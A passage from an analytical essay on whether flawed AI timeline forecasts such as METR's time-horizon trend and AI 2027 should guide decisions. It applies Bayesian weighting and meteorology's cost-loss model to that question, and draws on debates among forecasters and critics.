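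Forecasters can also keep measurement and judgement separate. For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and FRI asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if each of several hypothetical results came true. Measurements can then show which results have occurred, and the panel has already said what it expects to follow. This was only a pilot with eighteen respondents, but it used expert judgement to link test results to the wider world, which a trend in test results can't do.

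## The argument that a faulty forecast is better than none

Showing that a forecast has faults does not settle whether to use it, because anyone with a decision to make has to put something in its place. Defenders of AI 2027 made several versions of this reply to titotal. Nobody stated the whole argument at once, but its parts fit together like this:

1. The decision cannot wait for a better forecast.
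2. Every choice, including the choice to do nothing, assumes something about the future.
3. People can check and correct an explicit forecast, but not an implicit one.
4. This forecast is the least bad one available.
5. Therefore, people should rely on it.

As it stands, the argument isn't valid. Premise 4 only ranks forecasts, and the best of them may still be useless. A defender has to add a premise that the least bad forecast is good enough to rely on, and say what kind of reliance they mean.

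### Whether the decision can wait

A writer who works on AI governance defended premise 1 in a reply to titotal. If AGI may be near, people need to act fast, but they need good models to know whether it is near, and those take time to build and test. By the time a model satisfies a physicist, the chance to use it may be gone. The writer thinks this problem is especially serious in policy, because what is politically feasible differs radically between the next two to five years and several decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while someone who expects it in thirty might first build up expertise in industry or a federal institution.

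Some of the missing evidence would take a long time to collect. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, while METR's whole suite has 228. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect AI would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. A company that needs 99% reliability before it automates something is unlikely to get a usable forecast soon.

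But people can often put off a decision for a year, or commit in stages, and learn a lot in the meantime. When Kwa and colleagues published METR's trend in March 2025, nobody could test it on later models. The release of Claude Opus 4.6 eleven months later showed that the trend had been too slow. A student deciding in spring 2025 whether to leave university could have had that evidence by staying one more year. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some decisions, and it is most convincing for opportunities that will not come again.

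The governance writer looked for life decisions that people had based on AI 2027. Some had moved into AI safety work, and others had put off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. Some were saving more, while others were saving less so they could donate. The writer considers all of these reasonable hedges, since none does irreversible damage if AGI comes late. That is doubtful for people who put off having children, because they may be unable to have them later. The forecast also led people to opposite decisions about saving, and even a perfect forecast would not have been enough to decide between them.

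### Whether doing nothing is also a forecast

The governance writer also argues that inaction is a bet, because people who ignore AI 2027 still act on some rule, such as "staying in your current job is usually the right move", and that rule works only if the coming years resemble the past ones. In the comments on *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, Ben West asked titotal which models had a strong justification or had been tested successfully. If there were none, West didn't see how titotal wanted people to make decisions.

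Another commenter, JWS, answered that people do not need a toy model to make decisions about their lives. They could instead use common sense, which may contain knowledge that cultures have built up over time, or act on their best explanation of what is happening. West agreed that nobody needs a set of equations, but argued that intuition is one more model, with no privileged status. He said people should compare it with AI 2027 and may well find intuition better.

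West is right about this, and his point also applies to titotal, who refused to propose an alternative model on the grounds that precise yearly forecasts would only reinforce people's overconfidence. Yet titotal was confident that AI would not set off runaway progress merely by improving its own software, which is itself a forecast and an important one for timelines. Lifland complained that titotal had not said how likely AGI was by 2030, and argued that even people who want robust plans need at least a vague idea of the odds.

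Rejecting every trend doesn't get rid of the numbers either. One critic of AI 2027 believes that AGI still requires theoretical insights that nobody has had, so that no straight line on a graph can predict it. The critic's alternative is a "memoryless" distribution, in which the chance of AGI arriving in the next year is always the same, however long people have already waited. If that yearly chance is q, the probability that AGI arrives within t years is

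P(t) = 1 − (1 − q)^t

If the annual chance of AGI is a constant 2%, there is about a 10% chance of AGI within five years and a 33% chance within twenty. If it is 5%, the chances are about 23% and 64%. This model needs no data from METR, but somebody still has to guess the annual chance, and there is even less evidence for that than for a doubling time.

Premise 2 is therefore true, but it doesn't require anyone to have a specific forecast. Someone can sensibly pay into a pension without believing that AGI is forty years away, because saving makes sense on any forecast that gives a fair chance of an ordinary retirement. Many forecasts with early medians do, including Scott Alexander's. Most choices are compatible with a wide range of forecasts, so a person can often choose sensibly without deciding which one is right.

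Anthony DiGiovanni made a more radical objection in the same comments. He thinks people should hold a range of probabilities when the evidence is so ambiguous that any exact probability would be arbitrary. Suppose some action is worth taking only if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 10%, and the evidence fits anything from 2% to 30%. DiGiovanni thinks that, as far as the consequences go, both acting and not acting are then permissible. He agrees that inaction has no special status, but he denies that someone who does nothing must believe the chance is below 10%.

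Ryan Greenblatt replied that a range wide enough to include every plausible belief would run almost from 0 to 1 and give no guidance. He prefers to act on a best estimate that already allows for the model being wrong. DiGiovanni denied that the ranges have to be that wide, especially for everyday matters. Neither has refuted the other, but the dispute matters for premise 2. If DiGiovanni is right, people can make a choice without settling on a single number, and a defender of AI 2027 cannot argue that they must adopt its probabilities merely because they have no others.

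### Whether explicit forecasts get corrected

The best evidence for premise 3 is the case of AI 2027. The AI Futures Project published its code, titotal found errors in it, and Lifland withdrew one of his arguments and promised to fix the write-up. If Lifland had only announced a hunch that superhuman coders would arrive around 2028, titotal would have had no code to check for errors.

JWS offered two examples from economics to show that a formal model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in national output, which it never did. In JWS's view, this was a bad model of the world even if it was better than the alternatives or came from a more prestigious source. JWS also remembers people in the 2010s justifying austerity across Europe with *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff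 on how public debt affects economic growth. The paper became much less convincing after critics found a spreadsheet error. As JWS describes it, an average that should have covered about twenty countries included only fifteen.

The Samuelson example shows that a respected forecast can be badly wrong. To show that it was worse than no forecast, JWS would also need evidence of what people would have believed without it, since they might have overestimated Soviet growth anyway.

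The Reinhart and Rogoff case supports both sides. Critics could find the mistake only because the result came from a spreadsheet, as premise 3 implies. But by JWS's account, people had already used the result to win arguments about austerity. A correction helps only the decisions that come after it. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore in tension. The more urgent a decision is, the less time anyone has to check the forecast behind it, and the less it helps the decision-maker that the forecast can be checked. When titotal's critique came out, two months after AI 2027, a video about the scenario already had millions of views.

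Numbers can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. One sceptic of short timelines compares homemade AI forecasts with the budgets that local politicians draw up for railway projects. Supporters and opponents each adjust the expected number of passengers and new jobs until the total favours their side, and ordinary citizens can't spot the adjustments. The sceptic doesn't accuse the AI 2027 forecasters of bad faith, but thinks readers are equally unable to tell whether the numbers have been adjusted.

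In titotal's reconstruction of AI 2027's preferred method from the central estimates, the path to a superhuman coder takes about 42 months, and about 24 of those are the forecasters' direct guesses at how long AI will need to close a series of remaining gaps. Running thousands of simulations doesn't make those guesses any better founded. Lifland was reluctant to add a prominent disclaimer about these guesses because he feared that outsiders would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025, eight months after publication, the group added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

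An explicit forecast is easier to correct than a hunch for someone who reads the code. Most people see only the date and a graph, so they can't check the forecast any better than they could check a hunch, but they may trust it more because it looks technical.

### The least bad of which forecasts?

A commenter who had worked on forecasts of emerging technologies for more than a decade placed AI 2027 easily in the top 1% of the reports they had seen. They also thought such reports were usually very bad, including those that executives pay thousands of dollars for. JWS responded to this kind of praise by repeating another forum user's view that we should not grade models on a curve.

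The skill formula makes the objection precise. Suppose three models have skills of −60%, −40% and −10% relative to a forecast of no change. The third is the least bad, but anyone who used it would do worse than someone who assumed that nothing would change. Lifland accepted that a model's absolute quality matters too, but he thought the best available model was worth publishing because others could then criticise it and build on it. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, since a forecast can be useful to other forecasters long before it is good enough to plan a career around.

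It is also unclear whether AI 2027's model was the least bad one. Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, had made a simpler forecast from METR's results, with a median of 2030 and a probability of less than 10% for 2027. He thought far fewer of titotal's criticisms applied to it, though he conceded that it understated the uncertainty about the type of curve. In January 2026, titotal wrote that METR's exponential trend had held up for nearly a year and AI 2027's superexponential growth had not. But just over two weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 overtook METR's trend by a wide margin, and one year of data was also too little to tell AI 2027's exponential and superexponential curves apart.

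Gregory Lewis pointed out that people who want a better toy model can use a wide ensemble of models instead of choosing one. The ensemble can include models in which progress slows or stalls, and give AI 2027's model very little weight. titotal's critique had already sketched six curves that arguably fit the past data, each with a plausible story behind it. The table gives the dates when these curves reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder, which are a time horizon of a month and a half for Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland.

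| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with Jurkovic's central inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
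| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely. If they were, there would be a 50% chance of reaching Jurkovic's threshold by the end of 2027 and a 33% chance of reaching Lifland's. Now suppose somebody gives the top two curves 5% between them, the third 10%, and the slower three the rest. The chances fall to 15% and 5%. The ensemble contains the same six curves in both cases, so the disagreement has moved from the choice of model to the choice of weights, and Lewis didn't explain how to set them. JWS thinks that the arguments for and against each curve are what people should really be examining, and that the main value of a forecast like AI 2027 is to bring those arguments into the open.

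An ensemble does make it easier to learn from new evidence. On the first two curves, AI would have reached Jurkovic's threshold, an 80% horizon of 240 hours, by mid-2026. In early May 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was about three hours, so it would have had to double more than six times in about two months. Anyone using the ensemble can now move nearly all the weight from those two curves to the others, while someone who had relied on either one alone would need a new forecast.

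However, the six curves are less varied than they look. titotal notes that most of them assume that current trends will continue, that superhuman coding is achievable fairly soon, and that METR's horizon is a reasonable measure of progress. If the last assumption is wrong, all the dates in the table may be wrong. A wide ensemble would also need forecasts that do not use METR's data.

### Whether METR's trend deserves any weight

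Witkin would not use METR's trend at all. He thinks its faults compound in unpredictable ways, and advises people to abandon it and look for better information. A reader commenting on his article in Transformer objected that the graph clearly contains some signal, so people should update their beliefs at least a little. Witkin replied that they should not update at all. He accepts that there is a signal, but thinks there is so much noise that any update would be no better than a coin flip. He makes one exception, for people who doubt that AI is improving at software engineering at all, who could safely conclude from the graph that it is.

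Bayes' theorem shows what a zero update would require. For two hypotheses, that AI's true horizon is growing fast and that it is growing slowly,

new odds of fast growth = old odds × P(result | fast) / P(result | slow)

Suppose someone initially gives fast growth a 20% probability. If METR's method would produce a steep line like the published one 60% of the time when growth is fast and 30% of the time when it is slow, the graph should raise that probability to 33%. If the method is noisier and those figures are 35% and 30%, the probability should rise only to about 23%. It should stay at 20% only if a steep line is equally likely whether growth is fast or slow.

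Most of Witkin's evidence does not establish that. Even if the human times are badly wrong, faster growth in ability would still tend to produce a steeper line. Memorised solutions are a more serious problem because they could make the line rise without a matching rise in ability, but Witkin has not estimated their effect. The graph therefore justifies some change in belief, though less than its admirers make.

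Witkin has a stronger argument against people who say that many other benchmarks show the same trend as METR's. These benchmarks may agree with METR's only because they share its errors. Their horizons often come from annotators' guesses at how long tasks take, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading companies tune their models to do well on all of them.

Witkin doesn't say where to find better information. Expert forecasts are the obvious substitute, but experts have not done better than the trend at predicting time horizons. Witkin predicts that people would finish METR's tasks faster if they were paid differently. A reader at Transformer made the more practical suggestion that he write down how much faster and ask METR or another group to test it. Witkin said he would consider this but was too busy to promise.

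### The dispute over biological anchors

Forecasters had a similar dispute in 2021 over Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the amount of computation in a human brain is almost no guide to how much an AI will need, because the two use computation so differently. Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the foundation where Cotra had developed the model, replied that the model helped to bound timelines even though it could not pinpoint a date.

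Karnofsky's defence is more modest than the five-step argument. He argues that a model can give a useful bound even if its median is wrong. But the direction of the error matters, and Cotra expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did. As an invented example, suppose AGI needs a million times today's effective computing power (the computing power of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms), and the computing power of training runs doubles every year. With Cotra's 30% annual gain in efficiency, effective computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and reaches the target in about 14.5 years. With Alexander's later estimate of 200%, it grows sixfold a year and reaches the target in about 7.7 years.

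After this correction, the model is still a usable guide to how late AGI might arrive, because faster progress only brings the date forward, but it is no longer a usable guide to how early. Someone who took a median of about 2050 as a reason not to prepare for AGI in the 2030s was relying on the number that turned out to be most wrong. If Yudkowsky is right that the comparison with the brain is uninformative, the model cannot provide a bound in either direction.

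### Extinction probabilities and forecasts of progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such estimates in academic work or private decisions. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that nobody can justify the estimates.

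An insurer can justify a probability with data on past accidents. Scientists can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts and estimate how often very large ones occur. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are guesses, and the guesses vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

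A good track record would not show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never states a probability below 1%. That forecaster is worse only on rare events, so the difference hardly affects the average score. If ε is the lowest probability the worse forecaster will state, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. When ε is 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

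Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the use of probabilities for such events in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Her main argument, a version of premise 2, is that Narayanan and Kapoor also have a model of the future, since they claim that restricting AI would increase the risk and that some policies are compatible with "a range of possible estimates". She asks how much restrictions would increase the risk and what the range is. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay likewise asked whether a policy that helps when the risk is negligible would also help when it is high.

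Hickman adds that numbers make it easier to follow how opinions change. Metaculus users gave a 34% chance on 15 December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, then 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Press articles from the same period ranged from "probably won't" to "No, Russia will not invade Ukraine". But this is a single event, and Metaculus users could draw on many earlier wars and military build-ups, so it doesn't show that they could estimate the chance of extinction.

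One of Hickman's examples supports premise 3 in a way she probably did not intend. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a certain AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman calls the change tenfold, so she may have meant a starting risk of one in ten thousand, which would be consistent. Readers can find this error with one multiplication, but they could not have found it if the sceptic had used the words "negligible" and "worrying" instead of numbers.

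Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects. Forecasters can build up a record on these because they are not unique or rare events. The problem with tiny probabilities also mostly disappears. After about sixty independent events that each have a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who gave each one 30% has a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who gave each 10%. Few people have scored that many AI forecasts, but more could within a few years.

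Their other reasons apply to forecasts of progress to differing degrees. The lack of past cases matters much more for AGI than for next year's benchmark scores. The lack of theory applies to both main kinds of timeline model, because no established theory connects AGI to task length or to the brain's computing power. The assumption that AI will need about as much computation as a brain is tenuous, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They also suspect a selection effect, in which people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. This could make researchers' timelines too short, just as it could make their estimates of risk too high.

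Milestones, unlike extinction, have the further problem that they can be easy to score without being important. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it had little relevance to policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

How thoroughly a government must justify a forecast depends on what it wants to do. If it cited a timeline to stop companies from training AI, it would owe those companies the same explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor demand for extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are less strict about preparing for economic disruption, where the stakes are lower and a forecast does not have to satisfy every reasonable person.

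### How much reliance the argument supports

The argument supports giving METR's trend or the AI 2027 model some weight alongside other evidence, but it does not determine how much. Weights of 10% and 50% are both consistent with all four premises, even if the model is the least bad. Choosing between them requires evidence about the model itself, such as how accurate its past predictions have been and how much the date it predicts depends on guesses.

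The argument better supports using a forecast to show that an outcome is possible, which requires less precision. It does not support planning around the median, because that requires a precise forecast, and the argument's premise is that nobody has one.

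## When a faulty forecast improves a decision

A forecast improves a decision only if the change in belief it justifies leads to a better action. A rough model might rightly bring someone's expected date for AGI forward by ten years without affecting any choice they face, while a much smaller shift could change the outcome of a close decision about switching careers.

### How far a belief should move

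Suppose someone expects AGI around 2050, with a standard deviation of 12 years, which puts about two thirds of their probability between 2038 and 2062. They then read a model whose forecast is 2032, and they know that such models also miss by about 12 years. The best estimate lies between the two dates:

new estimate = prior estimate + w × (forecast − prior estimate)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + forecast error variance)

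The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here the two variances are equal, so w is one half and the new estimate is 2041, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 years. If the model typically missed by 24 years, w would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 2046. If it missed by 6 years, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would move to about 2036.

The formula assumes that both uncertainties are normally distributed, that the errors are independent, and that neither estimate is biased early or late, none of which is quite true of timelines. A normal prior centred on 2050 with this spread gives a 2% chance that AGI arrived before 2026 and a 0% chance that it never arrives. A reader who knew that the model's dates were usually six years too early would need to correct 2032 to 2038 before applying the weight, and would end up at 2044.

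The weight should also reflect the model's real error, which may be larger than the error its authors state. For any weight, the expected squared error of the new estimate is

(1 − w)² × prior variance + w² × forecast error variance

Suppose a model's reported typical error is 6 years but its real error is 12. A reader who trusts the reported figure gives the model a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and their new estimate typically misses by 9.9 years instead of 8.5. That is still better than ignoring the model and missing by 12. But if the model's real error is 24 years, the same reader misses by about 19 years and would have done much better without it.

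The two formulas imply that using a forecast is worse than ignoring it only when its weight is more than twice the ideal. Someone who can't tell whether the ideal weight is 0.2 or 0.8 can therefore use 0.3 and expect to gain in either case. Overconfidence in the prior leads people to give the forecast too little weight. If a reader states a standard deviation of 6 years for their own guess when it should be 12, they give the model a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

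Several forecasts provide less evidence than they seem to when they rely on the same data. If two models both forecast 2032, each with an independent error of 12 years, the estimate should move to 2038. If the second model uses the same METR horizons as the first and makes the same errors, the estimate should stay at 2041, where the first forecast left it. A reader who treated ten such copies as independent evidence would end up near 2034.

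The prior may share data with the model too. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the prior and the forecast, the ideal weight becomes

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If a prior has an error of 12 years and a model has an error of 24 years, the model's weight falls from 0.2 when their errors are independent to 0.125 when the errors have a correlation of 0.25.

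All of this treats the model as a noisy but informative measurement. Someone who suspects the model is simply wrong may prefer to average the probabilities instead. With equal weights, the centre is 2041 either way, but averaging gives a standard deviation of 15 years instead of 8.5. The chance of AGI by 2030, which was about 5% on the prior alone, rises to 10% if the model is treated as a measurement and 24% if the probabilities are averaged. That difference may matter much more than the central date to someone deciding whether to prepare for early AGI.

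### The cost–loss model

Meteorologists have a simple model for deciding when a forecast is worth acting on. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits the modern version to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

Suppose that ice may form on a road. Gritting the road costs C, whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on a road that nobody has gritted, the delays and accidents cost L. When the probability of ice is p, leaving the road alone has an expected cost of p × L, so gritting is cheaper whenever

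p > C/L

Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, attributes this rule to Thompson and Brier, who showed in 1955 that it gives the lowest cost over a long series of such decisions. The only thing the rule requires knowing about the person deciding is their ratio C/L. Someone with a ratio of 5% should act at probabilities that someone with a ratio of 50% can ignore.

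Suppose an event happens on 30% of occasions, and a yes-or-no forecast warns of 70% of the events (the hit rate) and gives a false alarm on 20% of the occasions when nothing happens. Over 100 occasions, that makes 21 correct warnings, 14 false alarms, 9 missed events and 56 occasions with neither an event nor a warning. Someone who protects only after a warning pays C on 35% of occasions and loses L on 9%. The table gives the average cost per occasion for three people who each pay 1 for protection but have different amounts to lose.

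| Loss L | C/L | Never protect | Always protect | Follow the forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 5% | 6.00 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 0.30 |

The forecast saves money for the person with a loss of 5. The person with a loss of 20 more than doubles their costs by following it, because being unprotected is so expensive on the 9% of occasions when it misses the event. The person with a loss of 1.5 does slightly worse following the forecast than never protecting.

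The probability of the event is 21/35, or 60%, after a warning and 9/65, or about 14%, without one. A person whose C/L is below 14% should protect in both cases, and one whose C/L is above 60% should protect in neither. The forecast can improve a decision only for people whose C/L is between those two values, since only they should protect after a warning and not otherwise.

Richardson measures a forecast's relative economic value as its savings over the best fixed policy, divided by the savings a perfect forecast would achieve. For the person with a loss of 5, the best fixed policy is always to protect, at a cost of 1.00. A perfect forecast would save 0.70 and this one saves 0.20, so its value is 29%. For the person with a loss of 20, its value is −164%. The value peaks for someone whose C/L equals the event's base rate, where it equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 50% here.

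Richardson found the same pattern in real five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for the winter of 2001–02. People with a C/L of about 30% could get up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast from a single yes-or-no prediction. Those below 20% or above 60% got nothing from it.

A general skill score can therefore be a poor guide to a forecast's usefulness. ECMWF's probability forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on only 2% of occasions, had a Brier skill score of just 6%, but their value reached about 60% for people with a low C/L. Richardson explains that the Brier-based figure averages over people whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, few of whom had any use for a forecast of something so rare. In the few studies he found of real decisions, the ratios were low: 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for protecting orchards, and 12.5%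 for gritting roads in winter.

### Probabilities and fixed thresholds

A forecast given as a probability can benefit people with different ratios, because each can act at their own threshold. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, found that probabilities from ECMWF's system were worth more than a single forecast from the same model and, for many users, more than a single forecast made closer to the event.

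Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, found a similar gain when they adapted an AI weather model to produce many possible forecasts instead of one. The average of those forecasts had an error 11% smaller than the original model's, but the gain in value was much larger. For unusually high or low readings ten days ahead, the original model provided at most 7% of the value of a perfect forecast, compared with 32% for the new version.

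The probability at which someone acts on a forecast matters as much as the forecast itself. In *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, Richardson describes a user of ECMWF's six-day temperature forecasts for whom protecting against an event costs 10% of the loss it would prevent. This user gets 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting whenever the event's probability is at least 10%, but no value by waiting until it passes 50%.

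Planning around the median date of an AI timeline means waiting to act until AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. If the median is 2034, someone who plans this way assumes AGI won't arrive before then, even though they accept a 50% chance that it will. That is reasonable if the effort of preparing is about half as large as the loss it would prevent. But for someone who could avoid a large loss with little effort, a timeline used this way may be worthless even if all its probabilities are right.

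The probabilities in AI timeline forecasts are probably wrong. Murphy proved that fully reliable probabilities are worth more than base rates or yes-or-no forecasts at every value of the cost-loss ratio (C/L), but that unreliable ones can be worth less for some people. In the real and hypothetical forecasts he examined, moderately unreliable probabilities were still the best choice at most or all values of C/L. But those were weather forecasts, which can be checked against outcomes. AI timelines could be much less reliable without anyone knowing.

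### Why free information can do harm

Someone who reasons perfectly can't expect to lose by looking at a free forecast. Whatever it turns out to be, the action they would have taken without it is still available, and they change course only if another action now has a lower expected cost. Let K(a, f) be the expected cost of action a given forecast f. Then

Σ P(f) × minₐ K(a, f) ≤ minₐ Σ P(f) × K(a, f)

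On the left, the person chooses the best action separately for each possible forecast. On the right, they have to choose one action for all of them. The left side can't be larger, because the person could still choose the same action for every forecast.

If the person with a loss of 20 in the earlier example reasoned this way, they would pay 1.00 per occasion. Their expected loss is 12 after a warning and still about 2.8 without one, so they would always spend 1 on protection. The forecast is useless to them but harmless, unless they follow it and go unprotected when there is no warning, which raises their expected cost to 2.15. The person with a loss of 5 has an expected loss of only 0.69 when there is no warning, so they save by going unprotected then, and they should be willing to pay up to 0.20 per occasion for the forecast.

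The result holds on average. On 9% of occasions, the person who stands to lose 5 gets no warning and loses it, when always protecting would have cost them 1. The result also assumes that other people don't react to the forecast. If two governments read the same early timeline and each speeds up its AI programme to stay ahead of the other, both could end up worse off even though neither misread the forecast.

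Information becomes dangerous when someone misjudges its reliability. Suppose the person with a loss of 20 believes that the hit rate is 95% when it is really 70%. They think the event has only a 2.6% chance of happening when there is no warning. That is below their threshold of 5%, so they go unprotected. They expect to pay about 0.73 per occasion, less than the 1.00 it would cost to always protect themselves, but they actually pay 2.15.

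Someone who wrongly ignores a forecast, on the other hand, can lose at most what it was worth to them, which is 0.20 for the person with a loss of 5 and nothing for the person with a loss of 20. With a forecast this mediocre, trusting it too much is worse than ignoring it. Either person could lose almost 0.70 by ignoring a nearly perfect forecast.

ECMWF advises people to use an event's long-run frequency when a forecast has negative value for them. AGI has no such frequency, so someone who rejects a timeline relies on their own prior. If they choose "always protect" or "never protect" because of a badly wrong prior, ignoring the model is not the safe choice it is in the weather example.

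### How much weight would change the decision?

Forecasts of AGI have no known hit rate, so nobody can calculate their economic value. But the threshold C/L still shows whether an argument about a model's weight matters for a particular decision. In the earlier example of averaging, a model implied a 30% chance of some milestone and everything else a person knew suggested 5%. The smallest weight on the model that would make them act is

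w = (C/L − P_other) / (P_model − P_other)

| C/L | Weight at which acting becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 3% | They should act even with no weight on the model |
| 8% | 12% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 40% | They should not act even with full weight on the model |

titotal and Lifland disagreed about how much weight the AI 2027 model deserved. For people with a ratio of 3% or 40%, that disagreement has no practical consequences. Someone with a ratio of 8% needs only to decide that the model deserves more than 12%, and can leave open whether it deserves 15% or 50%. The exact weight matters most to people with ratios of 15% or 25%, and they have the strongest reason to examine the model's faults closely.

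Anyone who does this calculation has to estimate C and L, which may be as uncertain as the forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same timeline may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. More research on timelines would not settle their disagreement.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

Many people argue for preparing early because they think being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulation may be chaotic, and countries may fall behind rivals with more coherent strategies. If it arrives in 2050 instead, they argue, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will only have invested early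 in technical staff, monitoring and the ability to evaluate AI systems, all of which are useful anyway.

The basic cost–loss model leaves out that last advantage. Let R be what the preparation is worth if the event doesn't happen. Acting then costs C if the event happens and C − R if it doesn't, and it is worthwhile when

p > (C − R) / (L − R)

With C = 1 and L = 5, the threshold is 20% if the preparation is worth nothing without the event. If the preparation keeps 80% of its value even then, the threshold falls to about 5%. So a government can justify hiring people who understand AI on much weaker evidence than it would need for a measure that is useful only if AGI comes soon.

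R can also be negative. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty to the cost–loss model for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. If a false alarm about AGI does extra damage equal to the cost of preparing, R is −1 and the threshold in this example rises to 33%. The AI governance writer who defended acting on flawed forecasts admits that, in policy, overreacting to short timelines could do more harm than underreacting, partly because advocates who turn out to be wrong lose legitimacy. The writer doesn't think this is obvious and says it depends on the actual payoffs.

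Sarma and colleagues also give the case against putting too much weight on short timelines. Money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source development, and hold back defensive uses of AI. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Because these harms are spread out and delayed, decision-makers tend to underestimate C. If they put it at 1 when it is really 4, and L is 20, they will act at a probability of 5% when they should wait for 20%.

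They add that appeals to unequal costs can justify almost any amount of spending. If L is large enough, C/L is close to zero and even a tiny probability of early AGI justifies the spending. No plausible timeline could then change the decision, so the argument depends entirely on the estimate of the loss and not on the forecast.

The basic model also assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction e, the threshold rises to C/(e × L), and even an enormous loss may not be a good reason to act. A student who leaves university because AGI could be catastrophic should count only the part of the catastrophe that leaving would prevent, which may be very small and can't be read off a timeline, along with any direct benefit to themselves. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that forecasts in general are little help in judging whether an action would change the probability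 of an event, even when that probability is given as, say, 20%. Unlike gritting a road, which doesn't affect the weather, AI policy may affect when AGI arrives.

Someone who has already allowed for unequal costs through C/L also shouldn't add extra caution. Carter calculated what different policies would have cost airport users who relied on five-hour forecasts of cloud height in Seattle. Acting on the most likely category would have cost 10.9% of the losses that protection could have prevented. Combining each outcome's probability with its cost would have reduced that to 10.3%, but always preparing for weather one category worse than predicted would have raised it to 13.2%.

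Extra caution makes more sense for people who can't survive a bad outcome. Carter notes that an operator with limited capital may want to protect more often than the long-run rule recommends, to reduce the risk of being ruined by a series of losses. A government can't count on its mistakes averaging out either, because AGI would arrive only once. This is a fair reason to act at a lower probability when the harm would be irreversible, and equally to be cautious about preparations that can't be undone.

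Sarma and colleagues think security policy on dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building the means to evaluate AI systems too early. This argument is convincing for evaluation, which is fairly cheap and keeps much of its value if AGI arrives late. It is weaker for strict limits on AI development, where C is larger and much harder to measure.

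### When the best plans diverge

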